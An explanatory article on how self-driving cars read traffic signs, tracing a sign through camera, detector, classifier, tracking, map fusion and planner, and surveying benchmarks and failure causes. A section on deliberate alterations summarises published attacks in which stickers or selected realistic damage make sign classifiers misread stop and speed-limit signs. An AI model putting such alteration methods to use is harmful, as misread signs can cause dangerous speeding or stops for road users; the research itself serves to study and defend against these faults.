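# How a misread traffic sign travels through a self-driving car's software, and when it causes harm

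## How does a car get from a road sign to an action?

Traffic-sign recognition finds road signs in camera images and identifies what each one means. In ordinary cars it shows the current speed limit on the dashboard, and on many models it also adjusts the cruise control. Developers of self-driving cars use it, usually together with a detailed map, to make the vehicle obey speed limits and stop where the law requires. It relies on machine learning, in which a neural network trained on many labelled pictures of signs computes which sign a new picture most probably shows. These networks make mistakes, and whether a mistake causes harm depends on how the rest of the car's software, and sometimes a person, responds to it.

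Engineers distinguish driver assistance, where a human remains responsible for the driving, from automated driving, where the system does the driving within stated conditions, such as certain roads or weather. Both can use the same camera and network, but they differ in what happens to the network's output.

### The four-stage pipeline

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security in machine learning, describes systems like this as a data-processing pipeline with four stages. The system collects input from sensors or stored data, converts it into a digital form that a model can use, runs the model to get an output, and passes that output to another system or a person to act on. In the survey's car example, the input is a video image, the digital form is a set of pixels, the output means "stop sign", and the action is stopping the car.

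The second example is a program that guards a computer network. It collects network events and groups them into flows, which are records of traffic between machines. A model labels a flow as an attack, and the system then blocks further traffic from that internet address. The program has the same structure as the car's software, and errors cause harm in the same way. A false alarm blocks a legitimate user, much as a falsely detected stop sign halts a car on a clear road. In both cases, the label has no effect until the fourth stage, when the system acts on it.

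*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) uses the same four stages for a car but writes the model's output as "probability of stop sign". Because the car must either stop or not, software between the model and the brakes has to turn a probability such as 0.7 into a yes or a no.

### From light to a box in the image

A real vehicle divides the work among many parts, which *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, 2022) groups into perception, planning and execution modules. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes this modular design as still predominant, although some newer systems also use a neural network for planning. Fixed interfaces between the modules let a developer test or replace one module without approving the whole vehicle again, as long as each module performs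 to its specification. However, a module receives only what the interface has a field for, and anything else the previous module computed is lost.

Suppose a car approaches a town, passes a 50 km/h sign at the boundary and then comes to a stop sign at a junction. The camera gathers light for a fraction of a second, and its electronics turn the light at each point into numbers and correct them for brightness and colour. The next stage receives a grid of coloured pixels, without any detail that was finer than a pixel or too bright or dark for the exposure. A sign that moved across the image during the exposure is blurred.

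A distant sign covers very few pixels in the camera image. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, gives a size as small as 10 by 10 pixels at 200 metres. A sign's width and height in the image are inversely proportional to its distance, so the same sign covers about 20 by 20 pixels at 100 metres and 40 by 40 at 50 metres, and the numeral fills only part of that. Other sensors help little with reading signs. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains that cameras dominate this task because signs are small, depend on colour and carry symbols, whereas radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) mostly add geometric information.

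Neural networks usually take images of a fixed size, so software first crops or shrinks the frame. Shrinking can erase a distant sign, though it does no harm to a nearby one. The detector then searches the image and returns a box around each sign it finds. It works much better on large signs than on small ones. The detector of Lazar and colleagues scored 0.90 for large signs and 0.51 for those smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding signs and placing the boxes accurately.

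In many designs, the software then makes a second crop, cutting out the box around the sign and scaling it to the classifier's input size. Enlarging a patch of 10 by 10 pixels adds no detail. The crop also removes the surroundings, which may include a plate under the sign that limits it to lorries or to certain hours, or the exit ramp the sign was meant for.

### From probabilities to one label

The classifier determines which sign is in the box. One network often both detects and classifies signs, but the two tasks can still fail separately. *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) points out that a detector may place the box correctly but attach the wrong class to it.

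Inside the classifier the last layer computes a raw score *z* for every class on its list. A standard formula, the softmax, converts these scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ))

The results are probabilities, one for each class, that add up to 1. Papernot and colleagues note that this is the most common form of output for a classifier. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a sign that fits none of the classes still has them divided among those classes. For example, a classifier with classes only for limits of 30, 50 and 80 divides the probability among those three when shown a 40 sign, unless its designers added a class for "none of these".

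Here are three invented outputs from a classifier with four classes.

| Image | Limit 30 | Limit 50 | Limit 80 | Stop | Label passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Limit 50 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.02 | Limit 50 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Limit 50 |

If the software passes on only the name of the most probable class, its output is the same for all three images. Many systems also pass on that class's probability, called the confidence score. This separates A from the other two, but B and C both arrive as "limit 50, score 0.52". If the label for B is wrong, the true limit is most likely 80 and the car will annoy the drivers behind it. If the label for C is wrong, the car will probably do 50 where the limit is 30. A planner with the full list of probabilities could slow down for C and not for B, but one with only the label and score has no basis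 for treating them differently.

The score equals the chance that the label is right only if the model is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 52% of labels with a score near 0.52 are correct. The softmax formula does not guarantee calibration.

The software then drops any detection that scores below a minimum, called the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, all three images yield "limit 50", but at 0.6, B and C yield nothing. Raising the threshold therefore replaces some wrong labels with missing ones, and the later stages cannot distinguish a sign dropped for low confidence from a road with no sign.

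### From a label to a rule for this lane

A camera delivers many frames each second, and the software has to decide whether boxes in successive frames belong to the same sign, a step called tracking. Tracking retains a sign when the detector misses it for a frame or two, and removes detections that appear once and vanish. Lazar and colleagues measured the effect on recordings chosen for their difficulty. Their detector alone found 73% of the real signs, and 66% of its reports were correct. Two standard trackers raised the share of correct reports to 70% and 72%, but lowered the share of signs found to 68% and 69%. The team's own tracker, designed for the way a sign grows in the image as the car approaches, found 74% of the signs with 71% of reports correct, a modest gain that still left many errors.

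Some systems set a stricter condition. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles*, a paper of 2026 on roadworks, accepts an ordinary temporary speed limit only after the software has tracked the sign for at least 15 frames in a row and at least 80% of the readings agree. In a window of 15 frames, that means 12. At 30 frames per second the window lasts half a second. The stage passes on one sign with one value and throws away the frames that disagreed. It has no effect on a misreading that repeats itself from frame to frame. (A related technique, spatial memorization, keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it.)

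Many vehicles also have a map that contains speed limits or signs, and the software compares it with the camera's result. If the two disagree, a preset rule chooses between them, and the software normally passes on only the chosen value. Designs differ greatly in how much they rely on each source. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a chapter of the Model S owner's manual, describes a function that works mainly from the cameras and is more accurate with up-to-date maps. Autoware, an open-source software package for self-driving vehicles, relies far more on the map. According to its mapping guide, the *Stop line* module, which stops the car at stop lines, uses only lines that the map links to a stop sign in an entry attached to a lane. The module therefore won't stop the car for a new stop sign that nobody has added to the map, even if the camera shows it clearly.

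Once the software has read a sign correctly, it must still decide whether the sign applies to the car, because the sign may be meant for a parallel road, an exit lane, the opposite direction or another class of vehicle. Lazar and colleagues' software first discards signs that are away from the drivable area, more than 100 metres off (about 3.3 seconds of driving at 108 km/h) or visible only from the back. A classifier then checks whether the content of each remaining sign applies to the car's path. The team tested the geometric part of the decision, which linked a sign to a lane if it stood within 5 metres of the lane and inside a polygon drawn from the lanes. This rule kept 89% of the relevant signs, but only 64% of the signs it marked as relevant really were. By comparison, their classifier for readability was correct for 89% of the signs it marked as readable. On these figures, it is harder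 to tell which traffic a sign applies to than whether the sign is readable. Zhao and colleagues list linking signs to lanes, road segments and rules among the tasks for future work.

The order of these stages varies, and some cars lack one or more of them. Zhang shows Baidu's Apollo, another self-driving software package, sending its results for signs and traffic lights to the planner alongside the tracked vehicles and pedestrians, without passing them through the same tracking stage.

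### From a rule to the brakes

Zhao and colleagues call the output of traffic-sign recognition "a compact semantic interface between visual perception and driving rules". On the other side of that interface, the planner combines the sign with the route, the car's own speed and the other road users to choose a manoeuvre and a speed. It treats the 50 sign as a maximum speed from a certain point onwards, and the stop sign as a point on the path where the speed must be zero.

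Autoware's *Behavior Velocity Planner* describes a planner that receives a path, the map and the vehicle's motion, and adjusts the speeds along the path to follow traffic rules. The planner uses the centre of the rear axle as its reference point, so it subtracts the distance from there to the front bumper to make the bumper stop at the line. Autoware's *Stop Line* describes the module for stop signs, which adds a safety margin before the line and a required waiting time. After that time, the module switches from a "stopped" to a "start" state and the car may move again.

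To stop within a distance *d*, a car travelling at speed *v* needs a steady deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*). At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) with 40 metres to go, that is about 2.4 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary braking. The controller receives the planned path and speeds and turns them into steering, throttle and brake commands. It does not receive the sign, its score or the reason for slowing down, so even a controller that works perfectly will carry out a mistaken stop as smoothly as a necessary one.

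In one experimental system, a large language model drives the car and receives sign information as English sentences, which makes it easy to see what is lost at this interface. The system, described in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025), removes duplicate and very small detections and ranks the rest in a fixed order: stop, yield, then speed limits of 30, 60 and 90. It then fills in a template that tells the model to limit its speed to the given number of km/h, or reminds it to be mindful of a stop sign. The templates omit the distance to the sign and the confidence score.

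### Missed, false and confused signs

Traffic-sign recognition can go wrong in three ways. The system can fail to report a real sign (a missed sign), report a sign that is not there (a false sign), or report one sign as another (a confused sign). *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives the example of software reading a 60 km/h limit as 120, which could cause dangerous speeding.

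A system can miss a sign because of a problem at almost any stage, such as a tree blocking the sign, a camera frame shrunk too far or a threshold set too high. Lazar and colleagues reported that their pipeline missed 0.49% of signs across 221,068 recorded driving sequences, and 1.16% on highways, where higher speeds give the system less time to detect each sign. These figures come from Qualcomm's private data and exclude signs that the system found but misidentified. The same team also saw false detections, in which camera-only software intermittently mistook the back of a sign for a readable front. They used lidar to correct this, because the reflective coating on the front returns much more laser light than the bare metal on the back.

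A fourth kind of problem occurs when the software recognises a sign correctly but applies it to the wrong road. For example, the camera captures a 30 sign on a service road, the classifier reads 30, and the relevance stage assigns it to the motorway alongside. As with a false sign, the planner receives a limit that does not exist on the car's road.

All of these are component-level errors, meaning wrong outputs from one part of the system. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines component errors as internal deviations from correct behaviour that spread to downstream subsystems. A system-level effect is a change in what the vehicle displays or does. Security researchers often use the term more narrowly. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), for example, applies it to collisions and violations of traffic rules.

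Perception errors and driving violations do not match one to one. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) explains that misperceiving an object in one frame need not lead to a collision, because the complexity of the whole system and the constant feedback between driving and perception can absorb the error. Errors in several different components can also produce exactly the same violation, so seeing a car run a stop line is not enough to tell which part failed. Zhang attacked two detectors that locate objects in three dimensions, measured both their precision and the safety of the resulting driving, and concluded that the damage to precision was decoupled from the damage to safety. His detectors looked for solid objects, not signs, so the result supports the distinction between perception errors and unsafe driving but does not show how often a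 misread sign leads to unsafe driving.

### What a label can do in different cars

How far a wrong label gets also depends on which systems the manufacturer has connected it to. In the simplest arrangement, the label goes to a display and the driver decides what to do. Some cars now on sale also use the label to help control the car, so Ullrich and colleagues' statement that traffic-sign recognition does not yet take control and "merely informs the driver" is out of date.

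Ford describes a cruise control that changes its set speed to 50 mph when the system detects a 50 mph sign, with an optional margin above or below the limit. Kia's *Auto set speed change (if equipped with navigation)* describes a function that starts once the driver sets the speed to the posted limit. The set speed then follows the limit automatically on roads with limits above 45 mph. Nissan warns 2025 Leaf owners that its comparable function may not apply the actual limit, for example near parallel roads, and that drivers remain responsible for choosing the proper speed.

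European law allows both arrangements. New cars in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements. The annex, in the version that the Council of the EU published, requires an ISA system to show the driver the speed limit and to have either a warning function or a speed control function. The same misread sign can therefore make one compliant car beep and change the speed of another.

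Tesla's function for stop signs goes further, because it brakes to a halt. When cruise control or automatic steering is on and the car detects a stop sign ahead, it draws a red line on the display where it will stop, slows down, and waits there until the driver presses the accelerator. Pressing the accelerator before the car has stopped has no effect. The red line shows the driver early what the software is about to do, but it protects less well against missed signs than against false detections. After a false detection, the car may slow down unexpectedly, as Tesla warns, and the driver can feel it. If the car misses a sign, the driver has to notice that no line has appeared and the car isn't slowing down.

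The effect of misreading a limit of 60 as 120, the confusion described earlier, depends on how the car uses the sign. If the car only displays the limit, the driver sees an implausible number and can ignore it. If the car has a speed warning, it stays silent at 90 km/h when it should warn the driver. If the cruise control adopts the limit automatically, the car begins to accelerate, and the driver has to notice and brake. In a driverless car, the planner's upper bound rises to 120, and nobody in the vehicle is responsible for correcting it. The car then speeds up unless other traffic, a bend in the road or a map entry holds the speed down.

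## Why do sign classifiers make mistakes?

Neural networks exceeded average human accuracy on the best-known test of sign classification more than a decade ago. The test is a poor guide to performance on the road because it leaves out much of what makes signs hard to read.

### What the German benchmark measured

*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of 51,840 images of 43 kinds of sign, cut from about 10 hours of video recorded while driving in Germany in daytime. To measure human performance, the researchers divided the 12,630 test images among 32 people, who could also look at enlarged and contrast-enhanced versions. In GTSRB's official league table, *Results*, people averaged 98.84% (about 147 mistakes), a group of networks from the Swiss institute IDSIA scored 99.46% (68 mistakes), and the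 best network listed scored 99.71% (37 mistakes).

Each image in the benchmark shows one sign with a narrow margin around it. People marked the signs' positions, so the classifier is never tested on a badly placed box. The review *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) points out that the sign fills most of the picture and the algorithm only has to pick the right class. Every test image belongs to one of the 43 classes, so the benchmark doesn't test how a network responds to an advertisement or an unknown sign.

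The selection also removed many difficult cases. It dropped rare classes, reducing the total from 70 to 43, and every sign that appeared in fewer than 30 frames, or 1.2 seconds at 25 frames per second. The benchmark therefore lacks signs that the car passed quickly or that were hidden for most of the approach.

Other collections also have gaps. Most of the Slovenian pictures in *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) come from a road-sign inventory, whose photographers worked in daytime and avoided bad weather. The 2023 collection GLARE is meant to test recognition in sun glare, but *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) found that the glare is mostly in the sky rather than on the signs.

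### Results on harder data

*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. It merged public datasets and internet pictures from many countries into a collection called TS-1M, with 454 classes and 233,611 test images. It compared 19 models, including ResNet50, a standard image network, and CLIP, which was first trained on pictures paired with text and then on signs.

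| Test images | ResNet50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| Signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels | 87.7% | 93.1% |
| Classes with fewer than 40 test images | 83.8% | 92.9% |
| Ten datasets kept out of training | 89.0% | 93.5% |

CLIP was the most accurate of the 19 in all four rows, but it still misread about one sign in 21 in the whole test set and about one in 14 in the rarest classes.

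For the last row, the team trained the models without a given dataset or any other images from its region, then tested them on that dataset. (One of the ten datasets covers the whole world, so the team could remove only the dataset itself.) GTSRB was among the ten. Without German training images, the models scored between 90.1% and 95.0% on it, compared with 99.71% for the best network trained on the benchmark itself, so their error rate was at least 17 times as high. Part of the increase may come from having 454 classes to choose from instead of 43, but much of the 99.71% score seems to depend on training and testing on pictures from the same roads and camera.

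TS-1M also consists of images already cropped to the sign, so it does not test whether a system can find signs. Papers on detection often do not test whether a detector trained on one dataset works on another. *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (October 2026) trains and tests its detector separately on Chinese, Bangladeshi and German data, and lists transfer between datasets as a limitation.

### Faults in preparing the image

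Some errors arise before the image reaches the network. A camera adjusts its exposure to the light, but when a car leaves a tunnel, the next frames are still exposed for the dark and come out too bright. A white sign can then look like a blank disc. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* lists conditions in which the system may misread or miss a sign, including tunnel entrances and exits, low sun, rain, fog and spray from other vehicles. It also lists causes in the car itself, such as residue from the wipers, a fogged windscreen or a heavy load that tilts the vehicle.

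Long exposures help in the dark but cause motion blur. Suppose a sign of width *W* stands a distance *Z* ahead of the camera and *x* to the side of its path. If the car travels at speed *v* and the exposure lasts for time *t*, the sign smears across the image by roughly this fraction of its own width:

*x* · *v* · *t* / (*W* · *Z*)

If a car travels at 100 km/h past a sign 0.6 metres wide and 4 metres to the side, an exposure of a hundredth of a second smears the image by about 2% of the sign's width at 100 metres and 9% at 20 metres. An exposure three times as long raises the smear at 20 metres to 28%, which can merge the strokes of a numeral. Stallkamp and colleagues noticed the same trade-off in their recordings, where distant signs had too few pixels and near ones tended to blur. Shaking on a rough road, which both Honda and Kia list, adds blur at any distance.

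Many electronic signs form their numerals from LEDs that switch on and off too fast for people to notice, and a camera with a short exposure can catch them while they are off. For example, if the LEDs are on for 2 milliseconds in every 10, a 1-millisecond exposure records some of their light only if it starts within a particular 3 milliseconds of each cycle, so the sign is completely dark in 70% of frames. An exposure longer than the 8 milliseconds the LEDs are off always records some light, so flicker is worst in bright sunshine, when exposures are short. If a sign lights its LEDs in groups, a frame may also contain only part of a numeral. Honda says the car's display may show the wrong speed limit when an electric sign is too bright or too dark, or when its figures are blurred or hard to read.

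Scaling can cause a fault that is harder to notice. Zhao and colleagues resized most of their crops to 224 by 224 pixels before training. Some resizing methods average neighbouring pixels, while others keep one and discard the rest, which leaves jagged edges. Some stretch a narrow crop into a square, and others fill the gap with a border. If the developers trained the network with one method and the car uses another, every image differs slightly from those the network learned from. Both versions look normal to a person and the software reports no error, so the only symptom may be lower accuracy.

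Zhao and colleagues measured a similar mismatch in text. CLIP chooses a class by comparing the image with a written description of each class. A version trained on class names alone scored 95.5%, but its score fell to 67.4% when the team added descriptions of the scene and the traffic rule during testing. A version trained with the longer descriptions scored 95.8% on the same test, so the loss came from changing the descriptions between training and testing.

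### Worn, hidden and unfamiliar signs

The sign itself may also be hard to read. Honda's list includes signs that are faded, bent, rotated, covered with mud or snow, or partly hidden by trees. Covering part of a sign can also change its meaning. For example, snow over the first digit of a 120 sign makes it look like a 20 sign.

In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how damage to signs affects a classifier. They collected 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones, and used them to train a program that adds realistic cracks, rust, dirt and fading to a picture of a clean sign. They then trained three versions of a classifier and tested each on photographs of signs with real damage. The ordinary version got 90.1% right. A version also trained on general image faults, such as blur and fog, got 93.4%, and one trained on the simulated damage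 got 95.4%.

Training on simulated damage thus removed about half of the errors. But the classifiers in this study had to distinguish at most 14 kinds of sign. A car sold in several countries must distinguish many more, so it would probably do worse on equally worn signs.

Classifiers can also misread undamaged signs. A country's speed limit signs usually share one design and differ only in the number, so the classifier has to tell them apart by a small part of the image. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* warns that the system may misread a minimum speed sign, or mistake numbers or pictures on other signs for a speed limit. Honda also lists signboards and structures that resemble traffic signs in colour or shape. In Honda's examples, the detector may have passed on something that is not a traffic sign. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and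 colleagues, 2020) reports this kind of fault in machine-learning products with millions of users. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next model processed it, although it wasn't designed for such inputs.

Even if the classifier reads the main sign correctly, the car may display a speed limit that is too high or too low. Honda warns that this can happen when a plate restricts the sign to certain weather, times or vehicles, or to a school zone.

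National differences add to these problems. Neighbouring countries can use different drawings for the same message, and *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) tested whether such differences affect recognition, in what may have been the first systematic comparison. Training data make the problem worse because most public collections are valid only for certain countries, as *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) notes. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on regions held out of training, ResNet50 scored 84.6% on Polish signs and CLIP scored 97.2%. CLIP's advantage may come from its use of text, but the researchers caution that the models also differ in architecture and in the data used to train them before the training on signs. CLIP's earlier training data may have included Polish signs.

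### Correct readings of the wrong sign

Honda and Kia both warn that the car may apply a correctly read sign to the wrong road. Honda's examples are signs at an exit or where a side road meets the main road. Kia adds signs between diverging roads and signs attached to other vehicles.

More training on cropped images cannot teach a classifier which road a sign is for, because the crop leaves out the surroundings that show this. Few datasets help developers build the later stage that checks it. GLARE records whether a sign belongs to another road, but *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* found that GLARE marks only one sign per image, even when several are visible, and that the choice of sign is inconsistent from one frame to the next.

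Signs on other vehicles are especially hard to handle. In some countries, lorries and buses carry a round sticker on the back showing their own maximum speed, which can look like a roadside limit. A roadside sign grows in the image and disappears within seconds, but a car following a lorry may have the sticker in view for many minutes. The classifier then reads the number correctly in frame after frame, even though the limit applies only to the lorry.

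### Deliberate alterations

People can also alter a sign to mislead the software. Researchers call an altered input an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong but a person would still recognise the object. The change may be too slight to notice, but on a road sign it is more often visible and easy to dismiss as a sticker, a shadow or dirt.

In the best-known demonstration, published in 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that physical changes to a stop sign could control a network's output. Inquirer Technology's *Automated cars get confused by vandalized street signs* reported that stickers on the sign led the software to classify it as a speed limit sign. The study tested the recognition software, not a complete car with tracking, a map and a planner.

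Later researchers looked for alterations that seem more natural. Khan, Choi and colleagues studied shadows, patches of light and simulated obstructions, all added digitally to images, in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (2025). Irshad and colleagues also used their simulated damage this way, selecting damage that made the classifier fail instead of adding it at random. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 4.6% on a set with 14 kinds of sign, and from 99.6% to 1.3% on a set of high-quality GTSRB images with 10 kinds.

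The damage also looked fairly realistic. The researchers asked 32 people to rate pictures from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Real signs averaged 4.17 and signs with the selected damage averaged 3.66. Two earlier kinds of alteration, using laser light and shadows, scored 2.17 and 1.66. A road-maintenance worker might therefore think a sign with the selected damage was just old.

Damage selected to mislead one network often misled others. On the 14-class set, the average success rate against other networks was between 45% and 64%, depending on which network the team had used to select the damage. On the GTSRB images, it was between 28% and 41%. Retraining on examples of the damage helped, but accuracy on newly selected damage rose only to 50.7% and 36.4%. The team also printed 50 altered signs and photographed them with a phone, indoors and outdoors. The classifier still misread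 them, but the team did not test a vehicle. UC Irvine (2025) reported that stickers can also affect sign recognition in consumer vehicles, although the result there also depends on later stages of the pipeline.

The same classifier design thus performs very differently on ordinary damage and on damage selected to fool it. Weathering is not tailored to confuse a particular network, and the ordinary version could still read 90.1% of signs with real damage. The 4.6% result under attack is therefore a poor guide to how often old signs cause errors, and good results on old signs do not show that a network can resist an attacker. Evtimov and colleagues concluded from their work on deployed systems that cruder manipulations were more likely than carefully selected damage and just as hard to defend against.

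### Why average accuracy hides rare errors

How can a network score 99.6% on a test and 1.3% on slightly different pictures of the same signs? Papernot and colleagues explain this in *SoK* with the theory behind machine learning. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and *h* the trained model. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is, and training looks for a model with a low expected loss:

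*r*(*h*) = E[ℓ(*h*(*x*), *y*)]

The E stands for the average over all images, each weighted by how often it occurs. Nobody knows these frequencies, so developers minimise the average loss on their training images and check the result on separate test images. With enough data, the theory guarantees that the model's expected loss will probably be close to the lowest that this type of model can achieve, but the guarantee doesn't cover individual images. If an image is rare enough, the model can be completely wrong about it with almost no effect on the average loss.

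Suppose that one sign in 1,000 has a certain kind of damage, and that a classifier reads 99.8% of all other signs correctly. Its overall accuracy is 99.8% if it also reads every damaged sign correctly, and 99.7% if it misreads them all. A test set the size of GTSRB's would contain about 13 such signs, too few to noticeably change the total. But 100,000 cars that each pass 50 signs a day would pass such signs 5,000 times a day. The errors would also cluster at particular signs, because every car with the same software would tend to misread the same damaged sign each time it passed.

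One remedy is to calculate accuracy for each class and then average the classes, so that a rare sign counts as much as a common one. This lowers ResNet50's accuracy on TS-1M from 92.6% to 86.3%, and from 87.7% to 77.7% for signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. The class average reveals weak results on rare classes, but not on rare versions of a common sign, such as a stop sign with an unusual pattern of rust.

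The guarantee also depends on the assumption that the car will meet the same mixture of images as the developers used for training and testing. Papernot and colleagues point out that most attacks work by breaking this assumption. An attacker puts up a sign that would almost never occur naturally, and every car on that road then meets an image that had practically no weight in the average. Driving into another country, replacing the camera or changing the scaling method can also break the assumption accidentally.

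## How do many camera frames become one belief about a sign?

Most tests of sign classifiers score each picture separately, but a car takes many pictures of each sign. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes a little over four seconds to reach a sign that becomes readable at 60 metres, and in that time a camera running at 30 frames per second photographs it about 130 times. The software has to combine the readings from these pictures into one result, such as "limit 50, 35 metres ahead". How it combines them determines which errors disappear and which reach the planner.

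### Following one sign from frame to frame

The tracker decides which readings belong to the same sign. For each new frame, it predicts where each known sign should appear, compares the predictions with the detector's boxes, pairs those that fit best, and corrects each sign's estimated position. It starts a new track for any box that fits no known sign and ends any track that goes unmatched for too long.

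Most trackers make the prediction with a Kalman filter, which weighs a predicted position against a measured one according to how uncertain each is. The usual version assumes that objects cross the image at a constant speed. This suits pedestrians better than signs, which hardly move in the image while they are far away and then move outwards quickly in the last tens of metres. Lazar and colleagues therefore run two filters in parallel, one that includes acceleration and one that also includes changes in acceleration. To pair a detected box with a track, they compute a score in which the overlap between the predicted and detected boxes counts for half, and distance and shape count for a quarter each.

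If the detector finds a sign in frames 10 and 14 but not in between, a tracker can also interpolate the missing boxes. In Lazar and colleagues' tests, this raised the share of signs found from 71% to 72% but lowered the share of reports that were correct from 71% to 70%. The team attributes the drop to brief false detections, which interpolation can also prolong.

Software can also match detections by the sign's position on the ground. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026), a simulation of cars that map signs as they drive, links detections that lie within 2 metres of each other and averages their positions. Averaging 25 independent measurements cuts the random error to a fifth. But if the camera points slightly to the left, all 25 positions shift in the same direction, and averaging does not reduce that error.

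### Voting and probability updating

Once the software has a track, it can take a majority vote among the labels. Suppose the classifier reads a certain sign correctly in 80% of frames, and its errors are independent from frame to frame. A majority vote over 5 frames is then correct 94% of the time, and a vote over 15 frames is correct 99.6% of the time.

A plain vote ignores how reliable each reading is. Probability updating takes this into account by keeping a probability for every possible sign and revising it after each frame with Bayes' rule. For two candidate signs A and B, the rule is:

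odds of A after the frame = odds of A before × P(reading if the sign is A) / P(reading if the sign is B)

Suppose the sign is either a 50 or an 80, both equally likely at first, and the classifier confuses them in 20% of frames. Each reading of "50" multiplies the odds of a 50 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each reading of "80" divides them by 4. After four readings of "50" and one of "80", the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. A majority vote would also have chosen 50, but it wouldn't have shown how likely that answer is to be correct. The starting odds can reflect other knowledge, such as how common each limit is on that type of road.

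*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) combines majority voting across frames with a second program that estimates the chance that the winning label is wrong. The program uses the number of frames, the share that agree with the winner, the number of different labels that have appeared, and the total certainty of the frames that agree. It clears its records whenever the tracker reports a new sign, so that readings of one sign do not count towards the next. In the study, voting improved accuracy on sequences of sign images.

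### Errors that repeat in every frame

These calculations are accurate only if errors in different frames are independent. If ten frames agree and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, multiplying puts the chance that all ten are wrong at 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the same sign through the same windscreen in the same light. If mud makes an 80 look like a 30, it does so in all ten. The ten frames then contain no more information than one, and the chance of error is still 20%. Software that applies Bayes' rule as though the frames were independent becomes overconfident. In the example above, five identical misreadings produce odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the wrong sign.

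Groß and colleagues call the multiplication "naïve" and discuss two alternatives. The software can use the lowest error estimate from any frame, but this works only if no estimate is too optimistic, because the rule tends to select the ones that are. Or it can use the highest estimate, which is safer but may be so cautious that combining frames brings no benefit. They deliberately built dependent errors into their own test data. They added simulated faults to 1,307 recorded approaches from the German benchmark, keeping rain, haze or dirt on the sign the same throughout an approach while letting motion blur vary.

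Whether errors in different frames are independent depends on their cause. A raindrop falling past the camera may spoil one frame and leave the next clear, whereas glare from a shiny sign can cause the same error in every frame. A single figure for accuracy per frame doesn't show this difference. Suppose trees completely cover 1% of signs, and the detector misses each of the others in a random 10% of frames. It misses 10.9% of signs in any one frame. Over ten independent frames, it finds practically all the uncovered signs, but it cannot find the 1% behind trees in any number of frames.

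Checks for sudden changes have the same weakness. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) tested whether a plausibility check would detect shifts inserted into the reported positions of road users. In one scenario, the check caught more than 95% of brief shifts larger than 0.4 metres. It caught fewer when shifts were inserted more often, because an error then tended to last for several frames, with no jump to detect.

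Long runs of errors are also more dangerous than scattered ones when the object is moving. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car waiting to turn left, which may pull out in front of an oncoming vehicle after failing to detect it over several frames. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car followed another vehicle. Detecting that vehicle in a larger share of frames helped prevent collisions only until the share reached about 75%, and the length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more. A road sign is easier to handle because it doesn't move, so software that has read it once can keep the result through a gap of any length.

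### Locking a label

Some systems stop voting after a while and lock the label. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) tests such a rule on video recorded at night on Indian roads. The system runs the detector on every third frame and keeps the last five readings of each tracked sign. It locks a label when at least three of the five agree and their average confidence score is high enough. Another label can then replace the locked one only if it has at least three readings and an average score higher by a set margin.

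Without any memory, the system correctly found and labelled 64.75% of the signs in the frames. Voting alone raised this to only 65.17%, while voting and locking together raised it to 75.33%. This is probably because wrong readings often came in runs too long for a five-reading vote to outweigh, for example when another vehicle partly covered the sign. A label locked before such a run would stay unchanged through it. The label changed between consecutive readings 2.23% of the time with voting alone and 0.69% of the time with locking added.

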